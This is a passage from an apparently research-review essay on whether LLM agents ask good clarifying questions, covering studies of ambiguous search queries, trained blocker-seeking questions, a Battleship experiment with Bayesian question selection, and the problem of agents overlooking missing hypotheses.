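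The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes a test by researchers at Tencent Hunyuan and Tsinghua University in which agents had trouble with ambiguous queries mainly because they didn't ask the user what they meant. Repeated searching didn't make up for this, and it often did worse than guessing.

Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for each question about a real blocker and penalising it for irrelevant or repeated questions. The trained model found more blockers, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software engineering, and vice versa, so the model learned something more general than a list of things to ask about.

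### Battleship with questions

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people and with Bayesian question-asking in a version of Battleship. One player, the Captain, looks for ships hidden on an 8×8 board. On each turn the Captain either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question to a partner who can see the whole board. The Captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots.

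The Bayesian method keeps a large sample of boards that fit everything the Captain has seen. For each possible question, it works out the probability p that the true answer is yes, according to those boards. It also allows for the partner giving a wrong answer 10% of the time. The expected information from the question, in bits, is

H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1), where H(x) = −x log<sub>2</sub> x − (1 − x) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − x)

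A question that splits the boards evenly is worth 0.53 bits, the maximum. If the answer would be yes on only a tenth of the boards, it is worth 0.21 bits. If the answer would be the same on every board, it is worth nothing.

The language model proposes several questions and the program picks the most valuable one. The program can also choose the square most likely to contain a ship, and decide whether to ask or fire. It asks if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, is greater than the chance of a hit now. Suppose the best shot has a 30% chance of hitting and an answer is expected to raise this to 35%. The program asks, because 0.95 × 35% is about 33%, which is more than 30%.

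The researchers collected 126 games from 42 people and had each model play 54 games with each method. Unaided, Llama-4-Scout used 18.5% of its questions to ask about things it could already have worked out, and GPT-4o used 14.6%. Both models used nearly all the questions they were allowed, and Llama tended to ask them early in the game. People and GPT-5 rarely asked a redundant question, used only about eight questions per game and saved some for later.

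Having the program pick the most informative question almost eliminated redundant questions, but it barely improved the accuracy of the two weaker models' shots because they made poor use of the answers. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%, and it beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. GPT-5 gained little from Bayesian help with its questions and shots.

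This study measures bad questions more precisely than the others because the researchers can calculate the value of each question. It doesn't test whether an agent notices that something is missing, since every player knows from the start that the ships are hidden.

### A missing detail and a missing hypothesis

Most of these tests remove a detail from a familiar kind of task. An agent looking for quick pit stops already has a place in its model for the missing time limit, just as the clinic's program may have one for whether the patient takes steroids. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, similarly represents uncertainty about what the user wants as uncertainty about a tool's settings and their possible values. That works for a missing date or destination, but not for a possibility the tool has no setting for.

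Better Bayesian questioning can even make a missing hypothesis harder to find. Suppose one of the ships in Battleship is bent, but the program samples only boards with straight ships. The language model might propose "Is any ship bent?" The answer is no on every sampled board, so the program values the question at zero and discards it. The clinic's program undervalues questions about a third disease for the same reason. Grand and colleagues built their set of possible boards by hand, and point out that an agent might have to learn such a model in less tidy settings.

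Statistical guarantees don't necessarily solve this either. Lin and colleagues describe a method in which a robot keeps every action that is probable enough and asks for help if more than one remains. They use past cases to choose the threshold, so that the right action is among those kept at least, say, 95% of the time. The clinic could meet that target even if the right treatment were missing for every patient with C, since they are only 2% of patients. It would ask about patients with two positive tests, but only because A and B are tied.

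Scoring rules can also discourage the most useful question. In the tasks that Trinh and colleagues built, the simulated person answers only questions that target a listed blocker and calls anything else irrelevant. Asking "What else could cause this?" might therefore lower an agent's score, even though a real specialist would probably find the question sensible. Training on that score could teach the agent not to ask it.

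The results still give some reason to worry that agents will overlook missing hypotheses. The GPT models that acted on false beliefs resemble the clinic's program when it is sure that a patient with C has A. Both could ask someone, but their confidence gives them no reason to. An agent that overlooks a missing time limit will probably also overlook a missing disease, because a missing disease leaves no obvious gap. But this inference comes from a different kind of task, and a missing hypothesis may sometimes be easier to notice because it produces strange results.

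Some studies come closer. Li and colleagues gave their learners data that needed a new kind of rule, but the learners had nobody to ask. Innes and colleagues built an agent that asked an expert what else mattered, but they had programmed its rule for when to ask.

A direct test could give an agent a medical guide that lists only A and B, a series of patients, and a specialist who knows about C and will answer open questions. Many of the patients should not have C, so that needless questions count against the agent as well as missed ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach by removing details from only half of its tasks. The agent's reasoning would show whether it noticed that two positive tests are rare under both diseases. Its questions would show whether it asked what else could cause them, or only whether the patient had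 A or B.
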